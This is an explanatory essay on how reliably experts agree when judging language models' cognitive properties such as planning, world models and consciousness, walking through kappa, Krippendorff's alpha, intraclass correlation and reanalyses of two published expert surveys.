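# How reliably experts agree when judging the cognitive properties of language models

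## What experts are asked to judge and what counts as agreement

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT and Claude are products built around such models. Their text often reads like the work of someone who thinks ahead and knows the subject, so researchers and policymakers have begun to ask specialists whether the models have the capacities that the text suggests. Capacities such as planning, holding a model of the world, knowing one's own states and acting as an agent are called cognitive properties, and a system may have one wholly, to some degree or not at all. A rater is a person who gives a judgment. The target is what the rater judges, which may be a model, one capacity of a model, a transcript or a theory.

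Raters often disagree. To measure how much, researchers must first define what the raters are judging and what counts as agreement.

### The system and the evidence about it

Two raters may disagree about "the model" only because one is thinking of the bare network and the other of the finished product. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment. They then train it further on example answers and human preferences, which alters the same numerical weights that hold its knowledge. Finally, they build it into a product with standing instructions, search, stored memory and tools, so that the model's output can trigger an action and the result comes back as new input. These additions can greatly affect performance. Lin cites GeneGPT, an early system that gave a language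 model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Evidence about either comes at three levels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a story from child psychology, in which Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. At the level of behaviour, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look and score its answer. This works with any system, but the model may answer correctly because its training text included a copy of this well-known test.

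At the level of internal representations, researchers record the network's activations while it processes the story and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read off where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. But a powerful probe can learn to solve the puzzle by itself, and a network may hold information that it never uses. At the level of mechanisms, researchers test whether the network uses the information by altering the encoded belief and seeing whether the answer changes. Van Duijn and colleagues regard this as the strongest kind of evidence but also the scarcest, because it requires access to the weights, so most of the work is limited to small models and narrow tasks. For models acting as agents, they found almost no evidence beyond behaviour.

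### Four properties, and why none of them is consciousness

Planning is, roughly, choosing present steps in light of a future outcome. A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that lets a system predict what will follow from what. Self-knowledge is accurate information about one's own states, abilities or limits. A system shows it, for example, by being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Agency is acting on an environment in pursuit of goals and adjusting to the results. Each term has rival definitions, and the choice between them affects the ratings.

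Consciousness, by contrast, means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A route-finder can plan a journey and a weather simulation can model a storm, but no one supposes that either feels anything. Conversely, van Duijn and colleagues point out that most animals do poorly on tests of reasoning about their own thinking, yet plausibly feel pleasure and pain.

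The two subjects are still connected. Some theories hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the system monitors it, so self-knowledge would be evidence about consciousness, and others give a similar role to agency. A rater who accepts such a theory may let their view on whether a model has experiences influence their answer on whether it monitors itself. Experts have rated consciousness in more detail than any other property in this area, so those ratings are useful data on how raters behave, but the figures may not apply to planning or world models.

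### Spread, reliability and validity

In this invented example, three raters score four very different systems from 0 to 100 on how well each one plans. Some months later, the same raters score four successive releases of a single model.

| Target | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted chatbot | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Small model | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
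| Large model | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Large model with tools | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Release 1 | 58 | 68 | 48 | 58 | 20 |
| Release 2 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Release 3 | 62 | 52 | 72 | 62 | 20 |
| Release 4 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 64 | 20 |

The spread of expert opinion about any one system is 20 points in every row, so a measure of that spread alone would be the same for both exercises.

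Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which differences in ratings reflect differences between the targets rather than between the raters. All three raters put the four varied systems in the same order, but they disagreed about the four releases. A ranked release 3 first, B ranked release 2 first, and C ranked release 4 first, which A ranked last. A standard index, the intraclass correlation, estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the targets. It is about 0.92 for the varied systems and below zero for the releases, which amounts to no reliability. Reliability fell because the releases differed less from one another, not because the raters were more erratic.

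Medical statisticians distinguish agreement from reliability. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) use "agreement" for how nearly identical the scores are and "reliability" for how well they distinguish the things scored. They note that reliability rises as those things become more varied. A Swiss study of breast tumours, *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, fits this pattern. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree on categories no more than chance would give and 1 when they agree perfectly. When five pathologists estimated the proportion of dividing cells in ten tumours of mixed grades, kappa was 0.56 to 0.72. When fifteen pathologists assessed three tumours, all of the middle grade, it was only 0.04 to 0.14. The drop cannot be attributed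 entirely to the similarity of the tumours, because the panel had also changed and three tumours is a very small sample.

Which quantity matters depends on the decision. Someone ranking systems needs reliability, while a regulator deciding whether one system clears a threshold of 85 needs a small spread. A reliability of 0.92 is not enough for the regulator, because A puts the large model with tools below the threshold and B and C put it above.

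Validity, which is separate from reliability, is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Suppose the three raters worked from transcripts and, without noticing, gave higher marks to systems that wrote longer to-do lists. Their reliability would still be 0.92, but if the systems never followed the lists, all three raters would be wrong about planning.

### The missing answer key

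No test can settle whether a language model plans, so there is no known answer against which to score experts' judgments. Medicine often has such a test. When a doctor suspects cancer from a scan, a pathologist can examine a tissue sample, and the pathologist's diagnosis then serves as the gold standard, or reference, for scoring both the scan and the doctor.

Medicine does have closer cases. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of latent tuberculosis, an infection without symptoms for which no gold standard exists. Such cases are common enough to have produced a literature on judging tests without a gold standard, which Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) review in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*. But doctors agree that they are looking for bacteria in the body, even though they have no sure way to detect them. Specialists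 judging planning or self-knowledge in a language model may also disagree about what they would have to find.

It may never be possible to check expert judgments of consciousness against a known answer. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) turn expert ratings into probabilities of consciousness, and they state that we can never directly assess which systems are conscious. Researchers could instead check a test on cases that everybody accepts, then extend it to other populations one at a time. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, describes this strategy and its main weakness, which is that a test becomes less accurate the more a new population differs from the one on which it was checked. Language models differ greatly from human patients. They have also learned from human writing, which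 is full of the reports of feeling that such a test might look for. A weak test may still justify some change in belief about whether a system is conscious, but it can't settle the question.

The cognitive properties are somewhat easier to judge because researchers can test parts of them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers recovered the positions of the pieces from inside the network, and when they edited this internal board, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the edited version. Experiments can therefore show whether a network tracks the board, but it is harder to establish whether it has a world model. Another network, trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, predicted the next turn almost perfectly but failed when researchers introduced unusual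 detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. Whether it had a world model depends on how much coherence the term requires. Experiments cannot settle that definition, so two raters can accept every result in both studies and still give opposite answers.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to assess measures of properties that no one can verify directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tests of language models. Checking construct validity means asking whether a measure covers all the important aspects of the property, whether it correlates with other measures of the same property and only with those, and whether it predicts performance elsewhere. For example, ratings of planning would deserve some trust if they predicted which systems will finish a long task,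 and this needs to be checked even when the raters agree.

### Four places where disagreement can come from

Raters may interpret the same question differently. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Experts in other fields also interpret questions differently. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a study of expert consultation on environment and health, describes a question about how well scientists could predict a chemical's harm from studies of human populations. One expert answered "very low" because, as far as this expert knew, no such studies existed. A colleague with the same knowledge of the chemical could have taken the question to be about the strength of the method and answered quite differently. Shiller and colleagues note that, for language models, the answer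 to even a plain item such as whether a system prefers certain activities depends on what the rater thinks a genuine preference requires.

Experts may also have seen different evidence. Outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of the newest models, and Shiller and colleagues add that few people keep up with the behavioural quirks of several current models. A developer's employee who has read internal results, an academic who studies last year's open model and a philosopher who chats with a free product could all answer carefully and still describe different things.

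Raters who use the same definition and see the same evidence may still hold different theories about what that evidence shows. A question is theory-laden when its answer depends on the rater's theory as well as on the facts about the system. For example, theories of consciousness differ on whether biological neurons are strong evidence of consciousness or incidental to it. Similarly, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that models which generate text one fragment at a time lack world models in principle, and someone who accepts that argument will interpret the Othello result differently from someone who does not.

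Last, when individual raters judge the same case differently on different occasions, some of the disagreement between raters is due to chance. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors and judges who decide the same matter differently in the morning and in the afternoon. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites results for pathologists who re-read breast biopsies six months after first diagnosing them. Their two diagnoses matched in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of an early, non-invasive form, and only 53% of benign samples with abnormal-looking cells.

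These sources of disagreement call for different remedies, which helps the organiser of a rating exercise tell them apart. A shared definition should reduce disagreement over meaning, and a shared file of evidence should reduce disagreement caused by unequal information. Disagreement caused by conflicting theories should remain after both. Asking the same rater to judge the same item again some weeks later reveals noise. In practice, the sources can occur together. The Swiss pathologists differed over which cells to count as positive, but that alone did not explain their inconsistency.

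The list is not complete. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) identified ten causes from the literature and interviews, including competence and financial interest. Financial interest is a concern here because many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that sell them.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies differ in whom they count as experts. Shiller and colleagues contacted specialists in what AI systems can do, who did not need to be specialists in consciousness, to judge the systems. They approached about 30 people in philosophy of mind and cognitive science to judge how plausible the theories were. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much wider survey, in which 303 researchers from various fields and career stages said what a system needs to be intelligent and which of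 those things current models lack.

Each relevant field provides only part of the expertise needed to judge a model's cognitive properties. Machine-learning researchers know how developers build the systems and, in some cases, what happens inside them. Psychologists know how a test can mislead, since a child may fail because the wording was confusing and a model may fail because of the answer format. Researchers who study animals have long experience with two opposite errors, seeing human traits everywhere and refusing to see any capacity that takes an unfamiliar form. Philosophers study what a speaker is committed to by using terms such as "belief" or "agent". Deroover and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "expert pertinence", meaning that a person can be competent and unbiased while it remains unclear whether their competence is the relevant kind. They give the example of alcohol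 policy, where it is unclear how much weight to give health promoters, social workers and the drinks industry.

Expert judgments about most cognitive properties of language models cannot be checked against a later outcome, as weather forecasts can. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, so anyone can compare their accuracy and give the better ones more weight. The organiser of a study on language models has to choose raters by training, publications or reputation, and cannot check whether they judge planning or self-knowledge more accurately than the people left out.

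## How agreement between raters is calculated

Without an answer key, an organiser can still compare the raters with one another. Statisticians have devised many coefficients for this, and the right one depends on whether raters choose categories or give numbers, how many raters there are, and whether every rater judged every item. The arithmetic is the same whatever the raters judge, and one of the clearest examples of what can go wrong involves judgments of dogs' eyes rather than language models.

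### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of the same 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was sound enough for the dog to breed. Both approved 52 eyes and both rejected one, so they agreed on 53 of 60, or 88%.

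That figure flatters them. The first examiner approved 58 of the 60 eyes and the second 53, and two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree even if neither of them looks at the dog. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both raters would approve, (58/60) × (53/60), plus the probability that both would reject, (2/60) × (7/60). That comes to 0.858. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18, which is not far above chance.

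Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. To show its cause, Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements and changed only the balance of the agreements, so that the examiners agreed on approving 27 eyes and rejecting 26. Raw agreement was still 88%, but chance agreement fell to 0.50 and kappa rose to 0.77. When one verdict is rare, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements eliminate most of the possible agreement above chance.

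Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) sets out both positions. The statistician Kilem Gwet rejects the usual estimate of chance agreement because it treats every rating as if the rater had made it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when the targets are very alike. The dog data give the second view some support. When the two verdicts were scored separately, agreement was 94% for approvals but only 22% for rejections, so the examiners were poor at agreeing on which eyes were bad, which the 88% figure did not show.

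Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is therefore a sensible addition to kappa. Another is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the observed agreement, minus one, and comes to 0.77 for the real left eyes. This is the value kappa would take if both verdicts were equally common, but critics object that in the clinic they are not. Gwet's own alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. In the examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, AC1 stayed close to raw agreement when all the agreement fell on one verdict, while kappa went below zero. AC1 avoids the paradox, but in such cases it adds little to raw agreement.

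Comparing kappas from different studies is risky for the same reason. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* checked hospital administrative records against patients' charts. In a random sample, 8.4% of patients had had a heart attack, and the two sources disagreed about 5.5% of patients. In a restricted sample, 29.8% had had one, and the sources disagreed about 12.0%, yet kappa was higher. A panel that sorts transcripts into "shows planning" and "does not" would face the same problem if nearly all the transcripts came from capable models.

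Such a panel would also have to treat transcripts from the same model as related, like the two eyes of one dog. Kowalska and colleagues warn that treating related targets as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### Several raters, ordered scales and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by measuring the share of rater pairs that agree. For one target, this share is the sum of x(x − 1) over all categories, divided by J(J − 1), where J is the number of raters and x is the number who chose a given category. If three of four raters say that a transcript shows planning and one says that it does not, the share is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5. Observed agreement is the average of this share over all targets. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. Kappa is then calculated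 from observed and chance agreement with the same formula as Cohen's.

Both versions treat every disagreement alike. On a five-point scale, a 1 against a 2 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa corrects this for two raters by penalising each disagreement according to its distance on the scale. Krippendorff's alpha does so for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

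Observed disagreement is the average distance between ratings of the same target. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the data set, regardless of target. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, for example as the squared difference between two numbers. Alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, because it uses whatever pairs of ratings exist. For this reason, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats it as the default for untidy data from many raters.

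For numerical ratings the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. It divides the variance in the ratings into three parts: T, from real differences between targets; R, from some raters being more generous than others across the board; and E, from everything else. For a single rater,

ICC = T / (T + R + E)

and for the mean of k raters,

ICC = T / (T + (R + E) / k)

These two versions, known as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k), measure absolute agreement, so a generous rater counts as a source of error. A consistency version leaves R out. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, ties the choice to how the ratings will be used. R matters if somebody will compare a score with a fixed threshold. If the scores only serve to rank targets that the same people have all rated, R can be left out, because a generous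 rater raises every target's score equally. When experts each rate a different subset of systems, part of R has to be included even for ranking, since one system may outrank another only because its raters were more generous.

The formulas also assume that the raters are a sample from a wider pool. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) allows an alternative in which the raters are the only ones of interest and the result applies to nobody else. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that this alternative is almost never appropriate, because a repeat of the study would nearly always use different people. Their argument fits expert panels on language models well, since a regulator who consults twelve specialists wants to know what specialists in general think and could easily have consulted another twelve.

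| Ratings | Usual coefficient | Copes with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | No |
| Two raters, ordered categories | Weighted kappa | No |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa | No |
| Any number of raters, any type of scale | Krippendorff's alpha | Yes |
| Two or more raters, numerical scale | Intraclass correlation | With adjusted formulas |

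### Why a survey about one system has no reliability

All these coefficients compare disagreement about each target with differences between targets, so none of them works when there is only one target. Suppose ten experts say yes or no to whether a particular chatbot has a world model. Fleiss' formula gives −1/(J − 1), which is −0.11, whether the experts split nine to one or five to five. If they are unanimous, it divides zero by zero. Krippendorff's alpha is zero for any split, because the observed and expected disagreement come from the same pairs of ratings. The intraclass correlation needs an estimate of T, and variance between targets can't be estimated from one target.

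When a survey asks researchers whether today's language models understand language, its organiser can report the share who said yes or, for numerical answers, the standard deviation and the full distribution. Those figures may be all a policymaker needs, but however many people reply, they do not show whether the respondents could tell a system that understands from one that does not.

If the survey asks about several properties of one system, the properties become the targets and a coefficient can be calculated. It would measure how well the respondents distinguish, for example, the system's memory from its planning, but not whether they can distinguish one system from another.

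### Thirteen experts and ten theories

Shiller and colleagues published the individual answers from their small survey on theories of consciousness, so their data can serve as a real example. Thirteen experts read a paragraph about each of thirteen theories and rated its plausibility from 0 to 10. Because they rated theories rather than models, the result is not evidence about how far experts agree on what any language model can do. Three theories have missing ratings. Ratings for the other ten are below, with the experts labelled a to m.

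| Theory | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k | l | m | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Workspace | 8 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Recurrent Processing | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Perceptual Recurrence | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Computational Analogy | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5.9 |
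| Biological Analogy | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Field Mechanisms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Attention Schema | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Higher-Order Thought | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Person-like | 5 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.3 |
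| Expert's mean | 6.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

We calculated the coefficients for these ratings ourselves, starting with three mean squares, which are averages of squared differences. For the theories, we squared the difference between each theory's mean and the overall mean, added up the ten squares, multiplied the sum by 13 (the number of experts) and divided by 9 (one less than the number of theories), which gives 24.14. The same procedure for the experts, multiplying by 10 and dividing by 12, gives 20.16. For the error mean square, we squared what remains of each rating after allowing for the theory's mean and the expert's mean. These squares add up to 653, and dividing by 9 × 12 gives 6.05.

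The second step converts the mean squares into variances, with the formulas that Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out:

T = (24.14 − 6.05) / 13 = 1.39

R = (20.16 − 6.05) / 10 = 1.41

E = 6.05

The reliability of a single expert's ratings, ICC(2,1), is then 1.39 / (1.39 + 1.41 + 6.05), or about 0.16. Only 16% of the variance comes from experts in general finding some theories more plausible than others. Another 16% comes from some experts giving higher ratings overall. These differences are large, with expert g averaging 6.2 and expert k averaging 2.1. The remaining 68% comes from individual experts' views of particular theories, combined with chance.

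For the mean of all 13 experts, the reliability is 1.39 / (1.39 + 7.46 / 13), or about 0.71. This panel-average reliability estimates how closely the means from this panel would match those from another panel of 13 similar experts. A second panel would probably rank the theories in broadly the same order, even though two experts picked from the panel would agree about very little.

Much of this modest reliability comes from one theory, Field Mechanisms, which covers proposals that tie consciousness to physical fields such as the brain's electromagnetic field. Ten of the 13 experts rated it 2 or less. Without it, the reliability of one expert falls from 0.16 to about 0.07, and that of the panel mean from 0.71 to about 0.48, even though the ratings of the other nine theories are unchanged. E changes little, from 6.05 to 6.25, but T falls from 1.39 to 0.55 because Field Mechanisms was the only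 theory whose ratings clearly differed from the rest.

Reliability depends on how much the targets differ, as in the invented planning exercise. The organiser could raise the coefficient by adding a pocket calculator to the list, since everyone would rate it near zero, but this wouldn't help the panel distinguish two competing language models. The targets should vary about as much as the systems that the ratings will be used to decide between. It also helps to publish E alongside the coefficient and to repeat the calculation without any target that everyone rates alike.

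The choice of coefficient matters as well. All the figures in the next table come from the same survey.

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, with ratings cut into 0–4 and 5–10 | 0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences, all 13 theories including those with gaps | 0.14 |
| ICC for one expert, absolute agreement | 0.16 |
| ICC for one expert, consistency | 0.19 |
| ICC for the mean of 13 experts, absolute agreement | 0.71 |
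| ICC for the mean of 13 experts, consistency | 0.75 |

Fleiss' kappa is the lowest because splitting the scale in two discards information, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement while ratings of 5 and 10 count as an agreement. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that someone defending a rating method could pick whichever coefficient makes it look best. In the dog study by Kowalska and colleagues, the same two examiners agreed on 57 of 58 right eyes, with a kappa of 0.91. A careless or dishonest author could likewise have published that figure and left out the 0.18. The organiser can easily prevent both problems by naming the coefficient and the targets before collecting any ratings.

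### How many experts a panel needs

Averaging over more people makes the mean more stable, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.157 and k = 13 this gives 0.71, as before. Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability t:

k = t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t))

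For the panel's average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8, k is (0.8 × 0.843) / (0.157 × 0.2), or a little over 21, so the panel would need about 22 such experts. Reaching 0.9 would take about 49. If Field Mechanisms is excluded, reaching 0.8 for the remaining nine theories would take about 58.

These numbers are rough. With thirteen experts and ten theories, the 95% confidence interval for one expert's reliability is about 0.05 to 0.44, so a panel could need anywhere from 6 to 80 experts to reach a reliability of 0.8. The formula also applies only if the added experts would resemble the first thirteen. Shiller and colleagues approached about 30 experts, and those who did not reply may hold different views from the thirteen who did.

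Almost any average rating can look reliable if the panel is large enough. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* had players of a rating game judge six objects for accuracy. In one group of 265 players, the reliability of a single player was 0.31 and that of the group's average was 0.99. Someone who saw only the second number might think that the players agreed with one another. A study of expert ratings should report both numbers, because the single-rater figure is the one that applies when an official later consults one expert.

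Averaging ratings does not remove a mistake that the raters share. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of judges who favour whichever answer they see first. Adding more judges with this bias makes the average more repeatable but no more accurate.

### Verbal labels for the coefficients

Researchers usually describe these numbers in words. On the most familiar scale for kappa, which J. R. Landis and G. G. Koch published in 1977, 0 to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. For the intraclass correlation, Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

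Other authors use different cut-offs. The 13-expert mean of 0.71 is "moderate" on Koo and Li's scale, "considerable" on the one in *A systematic review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer*, and "fair or good" on the one in *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography*. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set over another.

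A more serious objection than the wording of the labels is that they don't account for the factors that changed the coefficient in the examples above: the balance of the categories, the range of the targets and the number of raters averaged. The same experts' agreement is "moderate" with Field Mechanisms included and "poor" without it. Koo and Li say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They advise using at least 30 varied targets and three raters where possible, and judging reliability by the confidence interval rather than the single figure. For the mean of the 13 experts, that interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.91, which covers every label on their scale from "poor" to "excellent".

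Liljequist and colleagues argue that whether a coefficient is good enough should depend on its intended use. If an expert panel's ratings will only pick out a few systems for closer study, a reliability of 0.6 might do, since later work can correct a wrong choice. With a pass mark, experts can disagree about whether a system passes even when the coefficient is high, so the organiser would do better to look at how often two panels would put the same system on opposite sides of the mark.

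### Asking the same person twice

The largest part of the variance in the 13-expert table, 6.05, is also the hardest to interpret because it combines lasting disagreement between the experts with noise in their answers. Ten Hove and colleagues and Stanford AIMS Lab both point out that no statistical method can separate the two when each person has rated each target only once.

At least some of the 6.05 is probably lasting disagreement, but how much can't be determined from the ratings. In the table, expert c gave Computational Analogy a 10 and Biological Analogy a 0, while expert k gave them 0 and 9. Mood is unlikely to explain differences this large. On Biological Analogy, eight experts gave 6 or more and four gave 3 or less, so the mean of 5.5 describes almost nobody's opinion.

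The variance due to noise could be estimated by having the same experts rate everything a second time. If only chance has changed between the rounds, this variance is half the average squared difference between a person's two answers. For example, if the average squared difference in this survey had been 4, noise would account for 2 of the total variance of 6.05, and settled disagreement would account for the other 4.05. If it had been 11, noise would account for 5.5 and settled disagreement for only 0.55.

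Asking each of the 13 experts twice and averaging their answers would halve the noise in both cases. In the second case, this would raise the panel-average reliability from 0.71 to 0.79, nearly as much as recruiting nine more experts. In the first case, reliability would rise only to 0.74, because asking people again does not change what they believe. Recruiting more experts would also make the average more stable in the first case, but the organiser might learn more by finding out why the experts disagree, and should probably report the opposing views separately instead of averaging them.

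A second round held after only a few days can make the noise look smaller than it is, because experts may remember their first answers. Waiting a year can make it look larger, because they may have read new research and changed their minds for good reasons. A pathologist can re-read the same biopsy slide six months later, but a developer may have changed or withdrawn a language model in that time. The organiser therefore needs to save the transcripts or test results that the experts saw in the first round and show them the same material again.

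Experts can be checked against their own earlier scores by having them rate only some of the items again, provided that those items are a fair sample and the experts do not know in advance which ones will return. Koo and Li recommend measuring absolute agreement rather than consistency for this comparison. An expert who adds two points to every score in the second round keeps the same ranking, but the verdict on a system would change if its two scores fell on opposite sides of a threshold.

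## What surveys of researchers show

In most surveys, experts answer questions about today's language models as a group, so the results cannot show how reliably researchers tell one system from another. They can show how widely opinions vary, whether groups of researchers differ, and whether researchers agree about which capacities the models have.

### What 303 researchers said models lack

Bertram Højer and three colleagues surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey listed ten capacities, each with a one-line definition. It defined planning, for example, as "anticipating future events and organizing actions based on a deliberate strategy". Respondents ticked the capacities that mattered to their own notion of intelligence, then ticked the ones they thought current systems "such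 as ChatGPT" lack.

| Capacity | Matters for intelligence | Lacking in current models | Chance that two researchers gave the same answer on "lacking" (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% | 51% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% | 51% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% | 50% |
| Generalization | 86% | 54% | 50% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% | 50% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% | 50% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% | 51% |
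| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% | 51% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% | 56% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Of the 298 people who answered the second question, 58%, or about 173, ticked planning and 125 did not. The share of pairs who gave the same answer is therefore (173 × 172 + 125 × 124) / (298 × 297), or 0.51, compared with the 0.50 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

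Observed agreement averages 0.517 over the ten capacities. Respondents ticked 47.7% of the boxes, so chance agreement is 0.477² + 0.523², or 0.501. Fleiss' kappa is (0.517 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.03. When asked what matters to intelligence, respondents ticked 66.1% of the boxes. Observed agreement there is 0.624 and chance agreement is 0.552, which gives a kappa of 0.16.

In the study of dogs' eyes, kappa was low because one verdict was rare, even though the examiners agreed on 88% of cases. That explanation does not apply here, because neither answer was rare and raw agreement was barely above 50%.

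The kappa of 0.16 also depends heavily on one item, embodiment, which means being situated in a physical environment. It was the only capacity that a large majority considered irrelevant to intelligence, and without it kappa falls to 0.08. Højer and colleagues emphasise the broad agreement on generalization, adaptability and reasoning, which more than 80% of respondents chose. But most of the other capacities also got a majority, so respondents did not separate the ten capacities very sharply.

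The original list had three more entries without definitions, which respondents interpreted in their own way. Language understanding was marked as lacking by 36% of respondents, creativity by 50% and consciousness by 63%. Two researchers would agree on these entries about 52% of the time, the same as for the ten defined capacities. The one-line definitions therefore made no visible difference to agreement, though the comparison is rough because the capacities differ.

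### What an empty box means

Respondents who left a box unticked did not necessarily think that models have that capacity. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body. Some may have skipped it because the question asked about "criteria of intelligence" and they did not consider embodiment one. Others may have been unsure or in a hurry.

Of the items in the list, embodiment comes closest to having a known answer. If someone had asked the researchers directly whether ChatGPT has a body, nearly all of them would presumably have said no, but the agreement calculated from their ticks is 50%. The true agreement about planning or reasoning could also be much higher than the calculated figures. The 58% for planning is probably a minimum for the share who thought that models could not plan, and the kappa of 0.03 measures agreement in ticking boxes, which is only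 a rough guide to agreement about models.

Ticked criteria can also misrepresent a respondent's views. One respondent, who objected to the whole notion of intelligence, complained that the form required an answer to the first question and said they chose some criteria "under duress".

Højer and colleagues released the response data, and the individual answers should allow a better estimate of agreement than the percentages do. An analyst could measure how much of the disagreement arises because some people tick more boxes than others overall. Another option is to repeat the calculation using only respondents who ticked embodiment, since they evidently listed what models lack whether or not it mattered to them. But that group would over-represent people who tick boxes freely, and it still would not be clear what their remaining blanks mean. The survey could have avoided this ambiguity by offering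 "has it", "lacks it" and "don't know" for each capacity.

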